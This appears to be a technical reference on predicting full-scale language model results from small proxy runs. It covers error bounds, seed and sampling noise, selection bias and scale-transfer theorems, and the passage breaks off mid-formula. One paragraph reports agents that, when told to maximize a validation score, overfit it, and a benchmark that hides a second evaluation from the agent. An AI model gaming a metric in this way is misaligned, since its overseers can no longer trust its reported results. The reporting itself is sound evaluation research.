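# Predicting full-scale model performance from small training runs: error bounds, cost and the transfer of data effects

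## Proxy runs, full runs and the effect of a change in the data

A large language model is a neural network trained on text. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, so that it better predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large collection of documents. Developers decide which websites to include, how much computer code to add, how aggressively to delete duplicates and whether to filter out material that could make the model dangerous. These choices shape the finished model, and developers would like to know the effect of each one before they pay for the full training run.

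The most direct way to test a change in the data is to train the large model twice, once with the change and once without it. But developers can usually train a model of the largest size only once, as Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) noted in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey of methods for combining data sources, also says that budgets rule out full-scale trials of every candidate. Developers therefore use a *proxy run*, a cheaper training run that stands in for the expensive one, which is called the *full run* or *target run*. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes this as routine at frontier AI companies, where a data team uses small models to pick a dataset, then hands it to another team to train the large one.

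Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company tested every proposed change to the pretraining recipe, including changes to the data, on a "ladder" of smaller models before training Beam. The smaller models had roughly 300 million to 6 billion active parameters. Beam has 501 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active per token.

### What developers change and what they measure

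A *data recipe* is a complete specification of the training data: the sources, the proportions in which they are present (the *data mixture*), the filters and the deduplication. A *data intervention* changes one item in the recipe, for instance by adding a source or tightening a filter. Its *effect* is the change it causes in some measure of performance at a given scale. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, put this in the notation of causal inference. Write y(a) for the outcome with intervention a, and y(∅) for the outcome when the developers leave the training set-up ψ alone. Then

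effect = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ]

where E is the average over the random variation between runs. The size of the model belongs to ψ, so one and the same intervention can have one effect on a model with a billion parameters and another on a model with ninety billion.

The outcome y is usually a loss or a benchmark score. *Loss* measures how well the model predicts text it did not train on. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token, averaged over all tokens, so lower is better. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 1/8 has a loss of 3 bits per token. *Benchmark accuracy* is the share of test questions the model answers correctly. It is closer to what users care about but coarser, because the probability of the right answer can rise a good deal without overtaking that of a wrong one, which leaves the score unchanged.

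Both measures vary for reasons unrelated to the data recipe. A *random seed* is the number that starts a computer's random number generator. In training, it determines the initial values of the parameters and the order of the documents, so a different seed gives a slightly different model from the same recipe. Scores also fluctuate within a single run. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, varied by up to 1.7 percentage points across the last 30 saved versions of models with a billion parameters.

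How much the wobble matters depends on the measure. Meng, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *AutoData*, compared a random sample of a web corpus with a sample that a quality classifier had picked. With models of 125 million parameters, the random sample won clearly on loss, at 0.9484 bits per byte of text against 0.9954, while the spread between seeds was about 0.0002. On CORE, an average over 22 benchmark tasks, the same two recipes scored 0.1041 and 0.1043, and the seed spread for the random sample alone was 0.0125. Nobody could have chosen between them on that evidence. Only in larger models did a gap open on the benchmark, and at 1.3 billion parameters the random sample led by 0.2609 to 0.2470. (The loss comparison did favor the random sample somewhat, since the test text came from the same corpus.)

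### Three ways to shrink a run, and what shrinking saves

A developer can give the model fewer parameters, train it on fewer tokens, or draw those tokens from a smaller sample of the data.

A model with fewer parameters has fewer layers or narrower ones. Using fewer tokens makes the run shorter, which König and colleagues call under-training when the model keeps its full size. A long run stopped early differs slightly from a run planned to be short, because training normally reduces the size of its adjustments on a schedule that fits the planned length. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that the loss partway through a long schedule is higher than the loss of a run planned to end at that point.

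When the full run repeats documents, sampling the data has a separate effect from using fewer tokens. Beam's training passed over its code data 2.32 times on average, taking 8.4 trillion training tokens from 3.6 trillion distinct ones. A proxy run with a fiftieth of the tokens and access to the whole pool could avoid repeating any code, and it would then not reproduce the repetition in the full run. Reflection AI therefore shrinks the pool in proportion to the tokens to keep the number of passes about the same.

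Meng and colleagues used all three reductions at once. Their proxy model had 125 million parameters and trained on about 0.42 billion tokens from 880,000 documents, which they sampled uniformly from a selection of 14 million. A run took about ten minutes on one GPU.

The saving follows from a simple count by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. To process one token, a model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations for N parameters. Working back through the network to find how each parameter should change costs about twice as much again, 4N. Training on D tokens therefore takes about

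C ≈ 6ND

operations. The estimate is rough for very small models, partly because it depends on what goes into N. Kaplan and colleagues left out the tables that hold the model's vocabulary. Figures in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) show that this omission removes 8% of the parameters of a 902-million-parameter model, and 94% of those of a model with 5 million.

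Cutting N alone, or D alone, saves compute in proportion. Developers often cut both. After training more than 400 models, Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the number of tokens should double whenever the number of parameters doubles, and Reflection AI keeps the number of tokens per active parameter constant within each comparison on its ladder. If D = rN for some fixed ratio r, the formula becomes

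C ≈ 6rN²

and the cost grows with the square of the model's size. A model with a tenth of the parameters costs a hundredth as much to train.

Training Beam, which has 23.4 billion active parameters, on 23.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations and almost four weeks on 6,144 GPUs. A model with 0.5 billion active parameters and the same ratio of tokens to parameters is 47 times smaller and needs about 2,200 times less compute. The *cost ratio* is the compute used for proxy runs divided by the compute of one full run, and for twenty such runs it would be less than 1%. Under the square law, even smaller proxies would need far less compute, but Reflection AI found little signal in models with fewer than 0.5 billion active parameters.

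### Level, effect and winner

"Predicting the full run" can mean three things, and a method that is good at one may be bad at another.

The most ambitious goal is to predict the finished model's performance, such as its loss, and a more modest one is to predict the size of an effect. *Predictable Scaling* (Wesanekar, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which covers recommendation models at Meta, forecasts only the relative gap between a changed model and a baseline. It compares each forecast's error with the difference between repeated training runs of the same model. Reflection AI measures an effect by dividing the compute the baseline would have needed to reach the new loss by the compute the changed run used. It treats differences under 5% as noise.

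Often a developer only needs to know which data mixture is best. The developers of Soofi S, a German–English model with 30 billion parameters, ran their data comparisons on a smaller model, with about 1.7 billion. They did this to select a family of data mixtures, "not to predict the absolute performance" of the final model (*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, 2026).

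The invented numbers below show how a team can meet one goal and miss another. Suppose a team has four recipes, with recipe D as the current baseline, and measures benchmark accuracy in percent. For the forecast in the third column, the team fits a curve to several small runs per recipe and extends it to full size. The last column shows the accuracy the team would measure if it could train all four large models.

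| Recipe | Small-run accuracy | Forecast for the full run | Full-run accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 62.5 | 64 |
| B | 41 | 63 | 62 |
| C | 42 | 61.5 | 61 |
| D (baseline) | 40 | 58.5 | 58 |

*Prediction error* measures how accurately the level is predicted. In its relative form it is |predicted − actual| / actual. The forecast for A misses by 1.5 points out of 64, or 2.3%, and the average error over the four recipes is 1.4%. Using the raw small-run accuracies as predictions would give an average error of 31%.

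At full scale, recipes A, B and C improve on the baseline, D, by 6, 4 and 3 points. The small runs show gains of 5, 1 and 2 points, an average error of 1.7 points. The fitted curve's forecasts imply gains of 4, 4.5 and 3 points, an average error of 0.8, so the curve looks like the better tool so far.

*Decision accuracy*, a measure from *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), is the share of recipe pairs for which the proxy ranks the full-scale winner higher. Four recipes make six pairs. The small runs get one pair wrong (B and C), as do the forecasts (A and B), so both score 5/6, or 83%. Coin flips would average 50%.

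*Rank correlation* compares two whole orderings and runs from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical). Spearman's version takes the difference d between each recipe's two ranks and computes

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

for n recipes. Each method swaps one pair of neighbors, so Σd² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8 for both. Some authors prefer Kendall's tau, which carries the same information as decision accuracy on a different scale: without ties it is twice the decision accuracy minus one, here 0.67.

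*Regret* is how much worse the chosen recipe performs at full scale than the best candidate. Using the small runs, the team picks A, which is the best, so the regret is zero. Using the forecasts, it picks B and loses 2 points, even though the forecasts had a prediction error of only 1.4%, against 31% for the small runs. Decision accuracy and rank correlation did not distinguish the two methods, because they weight a mistake at the top of the list no more heavily than one further down. Wang and colleagues also use a less strict version of regret, in which the team trains the proxy's top k recipes at full scale and keeps the best. With k = 2, the team would have chosen A using the forecasts too, but would have needed a second full run.

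The small runs can identify the best candidate even when their raw scores are far off, because an error shared by all candidates cancels when their scores are compared. *Rank-Reliable Teacher-Guided Fitness Approximation for Expensive Evolutionary Optimization* (Garai and Samui, 2026) makes this point about a different search problem, the design of networks for tiny devices, and adds that a bias that depends on the candidate can reverse a pairwise comparison. In the table, the small runs fall short of the full runs by 19, 21, 19 and 18 points. The 18 points common to all four don't affect the ranking. B scores 1 point higher than C in the full runs, but its shortfall is 2 points larger, so the small runs rank it below C.

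### Sampling noise and scale bias

The *proxy gap* is the effect that a developer measures in proxy runs minus the effect in full runs. For recipe A against the baseline it is 5 − 6 = −1 point. That single number mixes two kinds of error. Imagine that the team could repeat its small runs without limit, with new seeds, new samples of documents and new test questions, and that the average effect of recipe A settled at 4 points. Call this the true proxy effect. Then

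proxy gap = (measured proxy effect − true proxy effect) + (true proxy effect − full effect)

which here is (5 − 4) + (4 − 6) = 1 − 2 = −1.

The first bracketed expression is *sampling noise*, the random variation that comes from the particular seeds, documents and test items used. The second is *scale bias*, which repeating the small runs does not reduce. In this example, the noise cancelled half of the bias. Noise of the same size in the other direction would have produced a gap of −3 with the same recipes and models.

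The two errors need different remedies. König and colleagues distinguish them using two terms from the social sciences, statistical validity (whether a finite, noisy sample gives a reliable estimate) and external validity (whether the effect in the small model holds in the large one). Training enough proxies secures statistical validity, but König and colleagues argue that only training at a larger scale can establish external validity. Repeating runs also averages out only the noise from factors that vary between them. Meng and colleagues trained four proxies per recipe with different seeds but on the same sample of documents, so averaging the results reduces the noise from the seed but not from the choice of documents.

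In the formula, "full effect" means an average over possible full runs, but a developer sees at most one. Heineman and colleagues conjecture that the fluctuation in the large model's score limits how accurately any forecast can reliably predict that score.

The rest of this reference uses theorems and experiments to examine sampling noise and scale bias. It also covers how much compute developers need to reduce them.

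## What concentration inequalities can and cannot bound

Separating sampling noise from scale bias requires averages over unlimited seeds, documents and test questions, which a developer can never compute. But a *concentration inequality* can bound the probability that the average of a finite sample lies far from the average it estimates. The standard versions require only that the observations be independent and that each one vary within known limits, so the developer doesn't need to know the shape of the distribution.

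### Test questions

Suppose a team trains two proxies, one on the baseline recipe and one on a changed recipe, and tests both on the same n questions. For each question, let X be the changed model's score minus the baseline's. X is 1 if only the changed model answers correctly, −1 if only the baseline does, and 0 otherwise. The measured effect is X̄, the average of X over the n questions. The team wants to know μ, the average of X over all the questions it might have drawn from the same source.

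Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, limits the distance between the two. Let w be the width of the range of X, here 2, and let s be any positive number. X̄ exceeds μ by ε or more exactly when exp(sn(X̄ − μ)) reaches exp(snε). A positive quantity can reach a threshold no more often than its average divided by that threshold, which is Markov's inequality. Because the questions are independent, the average of the exponential splits into a product of n averages, one per question, and Hoeffding showed that each is at most exp(s²w²/8). Therefore

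P(X̄ − μ ≥ ε) ≤ exp(ns²w²/8 − snε)

The right side is smallest at s = 4ε/w², where it equals exp(−2nε²/w²). The same argument covers errors in the other direction, which doubles the total:

P(|X̄ − μ| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²/w²)

With w = 2 the exponent is −nε²/2, the form that *DAAF* (2026), a paper on tracing the failures of AI agents, uses for its own paired differences. Setting the right side equal to a failure probability d and solving for ε gives the half-width of the interval around the measured effect:

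ε = √(2 ln(2/d) / n)

For 10,000 questions and d = 0.05, the interval is ±2.7 points, so a measured gain of 2 points would be compatible with no effect. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many questions.

The independence condition is easy to break. Results on ten questions about one reading passage tend to be positively correlated, so counting them as ten observations makes the interval too narrow. The proof in *DAAF* allows any dependence within a group of measurements as long as the groups are independent, which suggests that the team can average the ten results and count the passage as one observation.

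Drawing questions from a fixed benchmark is less of a problem. *ProbeID* (2026), a paper on verifying that software tools are what they are claimed to be, notes that Hoeffding's inequality also holds for draws without replacement and that Serfling's correction tightens it. If a team uses 2,000 of a benchmark's 10,000 questions, the correction reduces the half-width from 6.1 points to 5.4. But μ is then the average over those 10,000 questions, so the interval no longer accounts for chance variation in which questions were written.

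Hoeffding's interval is wide because it allows for two models that disagree on every question. Proxies trained on similar data usually agree on most questions. If they disagree on at most 10%, the variance of X is at most 0.1, and Bernstein's inequality, which uses the variance, gives a half-width of 0.9 points instead of 2.7. In practice the team has to estimate the variance from the same answers, which widens the interval somewhat. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026), a paper on AI agents that revise themselves, uses an estimated variance for paired gains between −1 and 1.

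*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026), a paper on testing explanations of how neural networks work, warns that a Hoeffding interval does not justify checking results repeatedly and stopping when they look favorable. The simplest remedy it gives is to divide the failure probability d among all possible stopping points, assigning 6d/(π²n²) to a check after question n, so that the total never exceeds d however long the test lasts. After 10,000 questions, the half-width for paired differences would be 6.7 points. In Asiaee's experiments, intervals that adapt to the observed variance gave the same kind of protection with 10 to 30 times fewer measurements.

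### Many candidates

An interval with a 5% chance of failure is little comfort to a team that computes a hundred of them. The *union bound* handles this case. The probability that at least one of k intervals fails is no greater than the sum of their separate failure probabilities, so giving each one d/k keeps the total at d. The half-width becomes

ε = √(2 ln(2k/d) / n)

With 10,000 questions, each interval's margin of error rises from 2.7 points for one candidate to 4.1 for 100 and 4.6 for 1,200, the number that Meng and colleagues' automated search generated. The intervals don't have to be independent, which matters because all the candidates share one baseline and one set of questions.

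The number of test examples needed grows slowly with the number of candidates, k, because it depends on the logarithm of k. It becomes large when the candidates are all the possible subsets of a dataset. A set of n examples has up to (en/m)^m subsets of size m, and the logarithm of that number grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. Inane, Haghifam and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Data Selection*, note that picking the best subset to within an error of ε then requires a validation set (a test set used to guide choices) of around m/ε² examples. For a subset of 100,000 examples and an error of 5 percentage points, that is about 40 million examples, ignoring constants.

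They also prove that no selection method can avoid the problem entirely. For any subset size below a third of the dataset, they construct classification tasks in which a good subset exists, but no selector can reliably find it with a validation set about as large as the training set. However, the proven lower bound on the excess error is only about 0.001 points when the subset is a tenth of the data and the validation set is as large as the training set, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a large error in practice.

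Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound also assume that the team fixed its list of candidates before it saw any scores. In an automated search, an AI agent writes each new candidate in response to the scores so far, so the candidates depend on the evaluation questions. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) solve this in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* by counting the information the agent could have received. In their "ladder", the agent submits a model and receives a single bit indicating whether the model beat the best so far. If the random seeds are fixed, the training data and a string of these bits determine each model the agent could propose.

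They take the union bound over those strings. With 50 submissions, the first one always counts as an improvement, so the seventh improvement can come about in roughly 14 million ways (49 choose 6). With 5,000 validation examples and d = 0.05, the half-width of the interval for a single model's accuracy is 2.4 points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh, so allowing for 14 million possible histories only about doubles the interval.

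Bertran and colleagues found that agents given one-bit feedback did as well as or better than agents that saw exact scores on eight tasks, including image classification and language modeling.

### Random seeds

All these intervals concern models that already exist, but a developer who wants to compare recipes has to average over seeds too.

Hoeffding's inequality applies to training runs as well as to questions, but the resulting bound is too loose to be useful. A model's accuracy lies between 0 and 1, so w = 1, and for n runs the half-width is √(ln(2/d) / (2n)). With three runs and d = 0.05, the half-width is 78 points. Reducing it to 2 points would take 4,612 runs. The bound is this loose because it uses no information about accuracy except its range of 0 to 100%, so it must hold even for a recipe that yields a perfect model with one seed and a useless one with the next.

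Teams therefore rely on the spread they observe between seeds. If single runs have a standard deviation of σ, the average of r runs has a variance of σ²/r, and the difference between two such averages has a variance of 2σ²/r. Its standard error is

σ √(2/r)

With σ = 2 points and three runs per recipe, the standard error of the measured effect is 1.6 points. If the team knows σ from long experience, a 95% interval is the measured effect plus or minus 3.2 points. If it has to estimate σ from the same six runs, using Student's t with four degrees of freedom widens the interval to plus or minus 4.5 points.

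These intervals are far narrower than Hoeffding's because they rely on stronger assumptions. The runs must be independent, the two recipes' scores must have about the same spread, and the scores must be roughly normally distributed. Three runs per recipe are too few to check the last condition.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, ran into a case that looks like a violation. They had spent weeks comparing training sets for a language model that reasons in Greek. Then they retrained one configuration with three seeds and changed nothing else. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a standard deviation of 4.4 points, and every difference they had been interpreting was smaller than the range of 7.7. They read this less as symmetric jitter than as an occasional failure that strikes roughly one run in three. A bell curve describes such a pattern poorly. (They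 were fine-tuning an existing model, which is a shorter process than training one from scratch, so the size of the noise may not carry over to pretraining.)

They also worked out how many seeds a proper comparison would have needed. To detect a difference Δ at the 5% level with a 90% chance of success, each recipe needs about

2 × (3.24σ / Δ)²

runs, where 3.24 is the sum of two standard values from the normal distribution, 1.96 and 1.28. For their largest effect, 6.3 points, that meant 11 runs per recipe, and for one of 3.2 points it meant 40. They could afford neither. Even these figures are shaky, because three runs say little about σ. If the scores did follow a bell curve, a 95% interval for the true standard deviation would stretch from 2.3 points to 28.

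Error bars on benchmarks usually reflect only the choice of questions. Kirouane and Petrocheilos put the error from this choice at 3.4 points for their 1,000 questions and judged the variation between training runs to be about twice as large. A developer who trains one model per recipe and reports the usual error bar leaves out the larger source of noise.

### Sampled documents

A proxy often trains on a sample of the documents that the full run will use, and another sample would have given another result. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply directly, because a model's loss isn't an average of separate contributions from its training documents. McDiarmid's inequality covers this more general case. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) restates it with its conditions. Let f be any function of n independent inputs, and suppose that replacing input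 i, whatever the other inputs are, can change f by at most cᵢ. Then

P(|f − E[f]| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2t² / Σcᵢ²)

Let f be the proxy's loss, averaged over seeds, after training on n sampled documents. If swapping one document never moves it by more than b, the sum in the exponent is nb². Setting the right side equal to d and solving for t gives

t = b √(n ln(2/d) / 2)

If b stays fixed, the bound grows with the number of documents, so it is useful only if each document matters less as the sample grows. If b shrinks in proportion to 1/n, then t shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, as it does for test questions.

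Meng and colleagues trained proxies on 880,000 documents, and the recipe their search found by minimizing loss beat a random sample by 0.0009 bits per byte (0.9475 against 0.9484). If the two recipes draw separate samples, the difference depends on 1.76 million documents, and at d = 0.05 the half-width is about 1,800 times b. The half-width is below 0.0009 only if no single document can move the loss by more than 0.0000005 bits per byte, which is a little less than half of 1/880,000.

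Swapping one training document for another may well have little effect on the result when the documents are typical. McDiarmid's inequality, however, requires the effect to be small for every document that the source could supply and every sample it could join, and nobody has proved this for large neural networks. Statisticians call this property *stability*. *Algorithmic Stability I* (2026) explains why it is needed to study how well a model does on new data: a trained model depends on all its training examples at once, so its losses on those examples are not independent, and the standard inequalities do not apply. *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (2025) obtains concentration under a weaker condition, which allows the effect of a swap to be random as long as large values are rare. This condition is closer to how training behaves, but a developer would still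 have to establish how rare the large values are.

A more practical course is to draw several samples, train on each, and treat the spread as one would treat the spread between seeds.

### Why the bound stays at the proxy's size

All the inequalities above bound the difference between a measured quantity and its own expectation. In McDiarmid's inequality, that expectation is E[f], the average loss of proxies with the same number of parameters, trained on the same number of documents. A larger sample of questions, seeds or documents tends to move the measurement closer to the true proxy effect, but not to the effect in the full run.

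A bound on the whole proxy gap is easy to derive from these pieces. Give the test questions, the seeds and the documents a third of the failure probability each, and call the resulting half-widths t₁, t₂ and t₃. By the union bound, all three hold at once with probability at least 1 − d. Since the proxy gap is the sum of sampling noise and scale bias, it follows that, with probability at least 1 − d,

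|proxy gap| ≤ t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + |scale bias|

More proxy runs and more questions shrink only the first three terms.

Even a sharper concentration inequality cannot bound a recipe's effect on a large model from small runs alone without an assumption about how the effect changes with scale. For example, recipe A could improve small models by exactly 4 points on average, with the same distribution of small-run results, whether it improves the large model by 6 points or makes it 2 points worse. A team that trains only small models cannot tell these cases apart, so its interval must contain both +6 and −2 to be right in both. Without a limit on how much the effect can change with scale, a guarantee that covers every case has to allow every possible effect.

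The recipe with the lowest loss in Meng and colleagues' search beat random sampling by 0.0009 in the smallest models, which had 125 million parameters. That lead was more than four times the spread between seeds. It fell to 0.0004 at 286 million and 537 million parameters, and the recipe was behind by 0.0003 at 897 million and by 0.0010 at 1.3 billion. The last figure is uncertain because the spread between seeds at that size was up to 0.0011, but the lead seen in the smallest models had gone. Running more seeds at 125 million parameters would have confirmed the advantage at that size without showing that it would disappear in larger models.

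### Published bounds on the proxy gap

No paper on automated data search appears to give a high-probability bound on the difference between a data change's effect in proxy runs and its effect in full runs. The inequality above is therefore derived from textbook results and leaves the scale bias as an unknown. Several papers come close to such a bound in different ways.

The nearest is by Inane and colleagues, who bound the difference between training on a full dataset S and on a subset I of it. They model training as the Langevin algorithm, which is gradient descent with random noise added at each step. The gradient is the direction in which the parameters should move to reduce the loss. For any measure q of the trained model that lies between a and b, they prove

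|E[q after training on S] − E[q after training on I]| ≤ (b − a) √(G/2)

G is the sum, over all steps of the full-data run, of the squared distance between the subset gradient and the full-data gradient, weighted by the step size and the noise level. The proof has three steps. First, the average of a bounded measure can differ between two distributions of trained models by at most the measure's range times the total variation distance, which is the largest difference in the probability that the two distributions assign to any event. Second, Pinsker's inequality bounds that distance by the square root of half the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how much two distributions differ. Third, for Langevin training, the divergence is at most G. The averages therefore differ by at most the measure's range times √(G/2). For accuracy, this bound is 10 percentage points when G = 0.02 and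 1 point when G = 0.0002.

This removes the part of the scale bias due to a smaller dataset, but only if everything else is the same in both runs, including the network, the number of steps and the schedule. The theorem does not cover a proxy with fewer parameters, because the distributions would then range over different sets of parameters, and the divergence could not be used to compare them. The bound also applies only to averages over runs, not to the result of any single run. G depends on the path of the full-data run, and developers use proxies to avoid doing that run. However, the selection method built on G worked as well with a single saved model from the first pass over the data as with twenty.

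Inane and colleagues tested the bound on two small image datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using ordinary gradient descent instead of the Langevin algorithm. They compared subsets chosen by various selection methods, each containing a tenth of the data. The correlation between the estimated bound and the actual loss of accuracy was 0.98 on CIFAR-10 and 0.80 on CIFAR-100. This is good evidence that G can be used to tell bad subsets from good ones, but a correlation doesn't show that the gap stayed below the bound. The points with the largest gaps also all came from one selection method.

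Unlike that result, the bound from Bertran and colleagues holds with high probability for an automated search, and they tested it on real agents. But the bound compares a model's score on the validation set with the same model's expected score on new data. The model's size doesn't change, so scale bias doesn't arise.

Three other results do connect models of different sizes, but they aren't concentration bounds, and they assume that the connection is well behaved. *σTransfer* (2026), on choosing which data to label next, proves that a narrow network and a wide one eventually lead to the same choice as both grow wider, provided that both approach the same limit and one option is best there by a clear margin. The theorem doesn't specify in advance how wide the networks must be. Wang and colleagues have a comparable theorem for a simplified type of network. *Always Learning, Always Mixing* (2026)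 bounds the regret of a data mixture by twice the error of its proxy, however large that error is.

### The winner's score is too high

Picking the best of many recipes adds another error, because the winner's measured gain tends to exceed its true gain. Suppose a team knows the baseline's average exactly and tests 20 recipes, each of which truly improves the proxy by 1 point. With three runs per recipe and a seed standard deviation of 2 points, each recipe's average has a standard error of 1.15 points. The largest of 20 independent draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the recipe with the highest average will show a gain of about 1 + 1.87 × 1.15 = 3.2 points. If the team trains that recipe again with new seeds, it should expect a gain of 1 point.

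Each measurement in this example is unbiased, but choosing the maximum introduces bias because the highest score is more likely than the others to have been raised by chance. The bias grows slowly with the number of candidates. With 100 recipes instead of 20, the winner would show 3.9 points.

Selection can also pick the wrong recipe. If one of the 20 recipes is truly 2 points better than the baseline and the other 19 make no difference, the better recipe ranks first only 46% of the time after three runs each. It ranks in the top five 84% of the time, so the usual remedy is to retrain the top few recipes with fresh seeds and compare them using only the new scores. The original scores tend to be too high because lucky runs helped these recipes get selected.

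With five finalists and 12 fresh runs each, the standard error falls to 0.58 points. This stage takes 60 runs, as many as the first round. Choosing the best of five on the new scores reintroduces a little of the same bias, up to 0.7 points if the finalists are equally good. A team that wants a reliable estimate of the winner's score, as well as a good choice, has to run the winner again or use an interval that covers all five finalists.

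In *When Should Agents Remember?*, the agent fixes its finite set of candidates before drawing the final test questions. This order matters because, conditional on the search, the candidates are constants and the new questions are independent of them. Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound therefore apply as if no search had taken place.

If the finalists train on the same sample of documents and answer the same questions as before, any advantage specific to those documents or questions will persist in the second round, even with fresh seeds. Bertran and colleagues tested an extreme case by giving agents the validation data and telling them to maximize the validation score above all else. In 38 of the 102 cases where the agents recorded a new best model, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on data the agents had never seen. *AutoDataBench* (2026), a test of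 agents that improve training data, guards against this with a second evaluation that it hides from the agent throughout the search.

Choosing the recipe with the best proxy score selects for scale bias as well as luck. Suppose 20 recipes are equally good at full scale, but their proxy effects vary with a standard deviation of 1 point because some suit small models better. Even if the team had unlimited seeds and questions and could measure each proxy effect perfectly, picking the highest would lead it to overestimate the full run's result by about 1.9 points. *Adaptive Proxy Evaluation for Autonomously Improving ML Agents*, by Baskaran, Hebbar and colleagues, describes this as a practical problem for automated search, where a weak proxy promotes candidates that look good early and fail later. Retraining the finalists at the same small size cannot expose such a candidate, because it really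 is better at that size.

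## Results that link small runs to large ones, and what they assume

A recipe can be better in small models and worse in large ones without any bad luck in the measurements. Take two new invented recipes. Let C be the compute of a run, counted so that one proxy run costs one unit, and suppose the losses are

loss of A = 2.00 + 0.80 C^(−0.1)

loss of B = 1.90 + 1.00 C^(−0.1)

The constant in each formula is the loss that the recipe approaches with unlimited compute, and the other term shrinks as compute grows. B approaches a lower loss than A but starts further above its limit than A does.

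| Compute C | Loss of A | Loss of B | Lower loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.800 | 2.900 | A, by 0.100 |
| 100 | 2.505 | 2.531 | A, by 0.026 |
| 1,024 | 2.400 | 2.400 | tie |
| 10,000 | 2.318 | 2.298 | B, by 0.020 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.201 | 2.151 | B, by 0.050 |

The curves cross where 0.20 C^(−0.1) equals 0.10, at C = 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If tokens grow in proportion to parameters, 1,024 times the compute means a model 32 times larger. With a proxy of 125 million parameters, the ranking would reverse at 4 billion parameters.

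A third recipe, D, has a loss of 2.10 + 0.80 C^(−0.1). At C = 1 its loss is 2.90, the same as B's, but D's loss stays 0.10 above A's however large C gets. The team cannot distinguish B from D using runs at C = 1, however many it does. The results below overcome this limit by using different assumptions about how losses change with scale.

### A limit on the proxy's error

The simplest assumption is that the proxy is never far wrong. Write P(r) for the proxy loss of recipe r and F(r) for its full-scale loss, and suppose that the two differ by at most e for every candidate. The team picks the recipe with the lowest proxy loss. Then

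F(chosen) ≤ P(chosen) + e ≤ P(best) + e ≤ F(best) + 2e

The first and last steps use the error bound. The middle step holds because no recipe has a lower proxy loss than the chosen one. The regret is therefore at most 2e.

Because a shared error cancels, the team can subtract the same constant from every proxy loss before calculating e. Between C = 1 and C = 1,000,000, the loss of A falls by 0.599 and that of B by 0.749. Subtracting the midpoint, 0.674, leaves e = 0.075, so the bound on the regret, 2e, is 0.150. The actual regret from choosing A is 0.050, which is lower than the bound by A's lead in the proxy runs, 0.100. By the same reasoning, a recipe that leads every rival by more than 2e in the proxy runs must also be the best at full scale.

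Because e is the largest error over all candidates at full scale, finding it requires the full-scale runs that the team wants to avoid. Testing more candidates can raise e but not lower it. A high rank correlation doesn't limit e, because one badly misjudged recipe among many hardly changes the correlation. If the proxy losses are also uncertain by up to t because of sampling noise, the bound becomes 2(e + t).

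*Always Learning, Always Mixing* applies this bound to OP-Mix, a method for choosing data mixtures that uses no smaller model. When new data arrives, OP-Mix starts from the current model and trains two *low-rank adapters*, small sets of added parameters that modify a network while its original parameters stay fixed. It trains one adapter on the new data and the other on the old mixture. To imitate training on 30% new data, it adds 30% of the first adapter to 70% of the second and measures the combined model's loss. It repeats this for other proportions, fits a curve to the losses and adds a small penalty for departing from an even mixture. It then trains the full model on the mixture at the resulting curve's lowest point.

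OP-Mix thus makes two substitutions, and the paper gives each its own error term. The merging error, ε_merge, is the largest difference between the loss after training on a mixture and the loss after averaging fully trained models, one per dataset. The adapter error, ε_LoRA, is the largest difference between averaging those models and averaging adapters. Their sum takes the place of e, so

regret ≤ 2(ε_merge + ε_LoRA)

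The penalty cancels because it is the same for the proxy and for full training. The proof also assumes the fitted curve matches the adapters' losses exactly, and it leaves out any error from training the adapters for less time than the full model. In the experiments that added datasets one after another, the adapters trained for 2,500 steps and the full models for 10,000 to 15,000.

The paper bounds each error term by the distance between two sets of parameters, multiplied by a constant that reflects how sharply the loss can change with the parameters. It does not estimate the distances or the constant, and it does not measure either error separately. For the merging error, it also cites evidence that the loss does not spike on the straight line between two models fine-tuned from the same starting point. This makes averaging plausible, but it does not show that the averaged model matches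 one trained on the mixture.

The paper measures overall regret, which is how far the loss from OP-Mix's choice exceeds the best loss found by trying many mixtures in full. In models of 150 to 530 million parameters, this regret averaged 0.9% and never exceeded 1.18%. In six comparisons, the share of new data at the lowest point of OP-Mix's curve differed from the true optimum by a root-mean-square average of 3.1 percentage points, and by at most 5.6.

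These results are stronger evidence for the method than for a small e. The loss barely depends on the mixture near its lowest point, so even a poor proxy would have low regret there. When the researchers halved or doubled the adapters' learning rate, which sets the size of each training update, the chosen share of new data moved by about 5 percentage points, but the loss after full training, about 2.53, changed by no more than 0.001. The experiments also compare adapter training with full training of the same network, so they do not test the error from changing model size.

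### Networks wide enough to agree with the limit

Wang and colleagues do address size. They recommend training proxies with a very low learning rate, and they support the advice with a theorem about *random-feature models*, networks simple enough to analyze. Such a network has two layers and computes

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ θᵢ σ(uᵢ · x)

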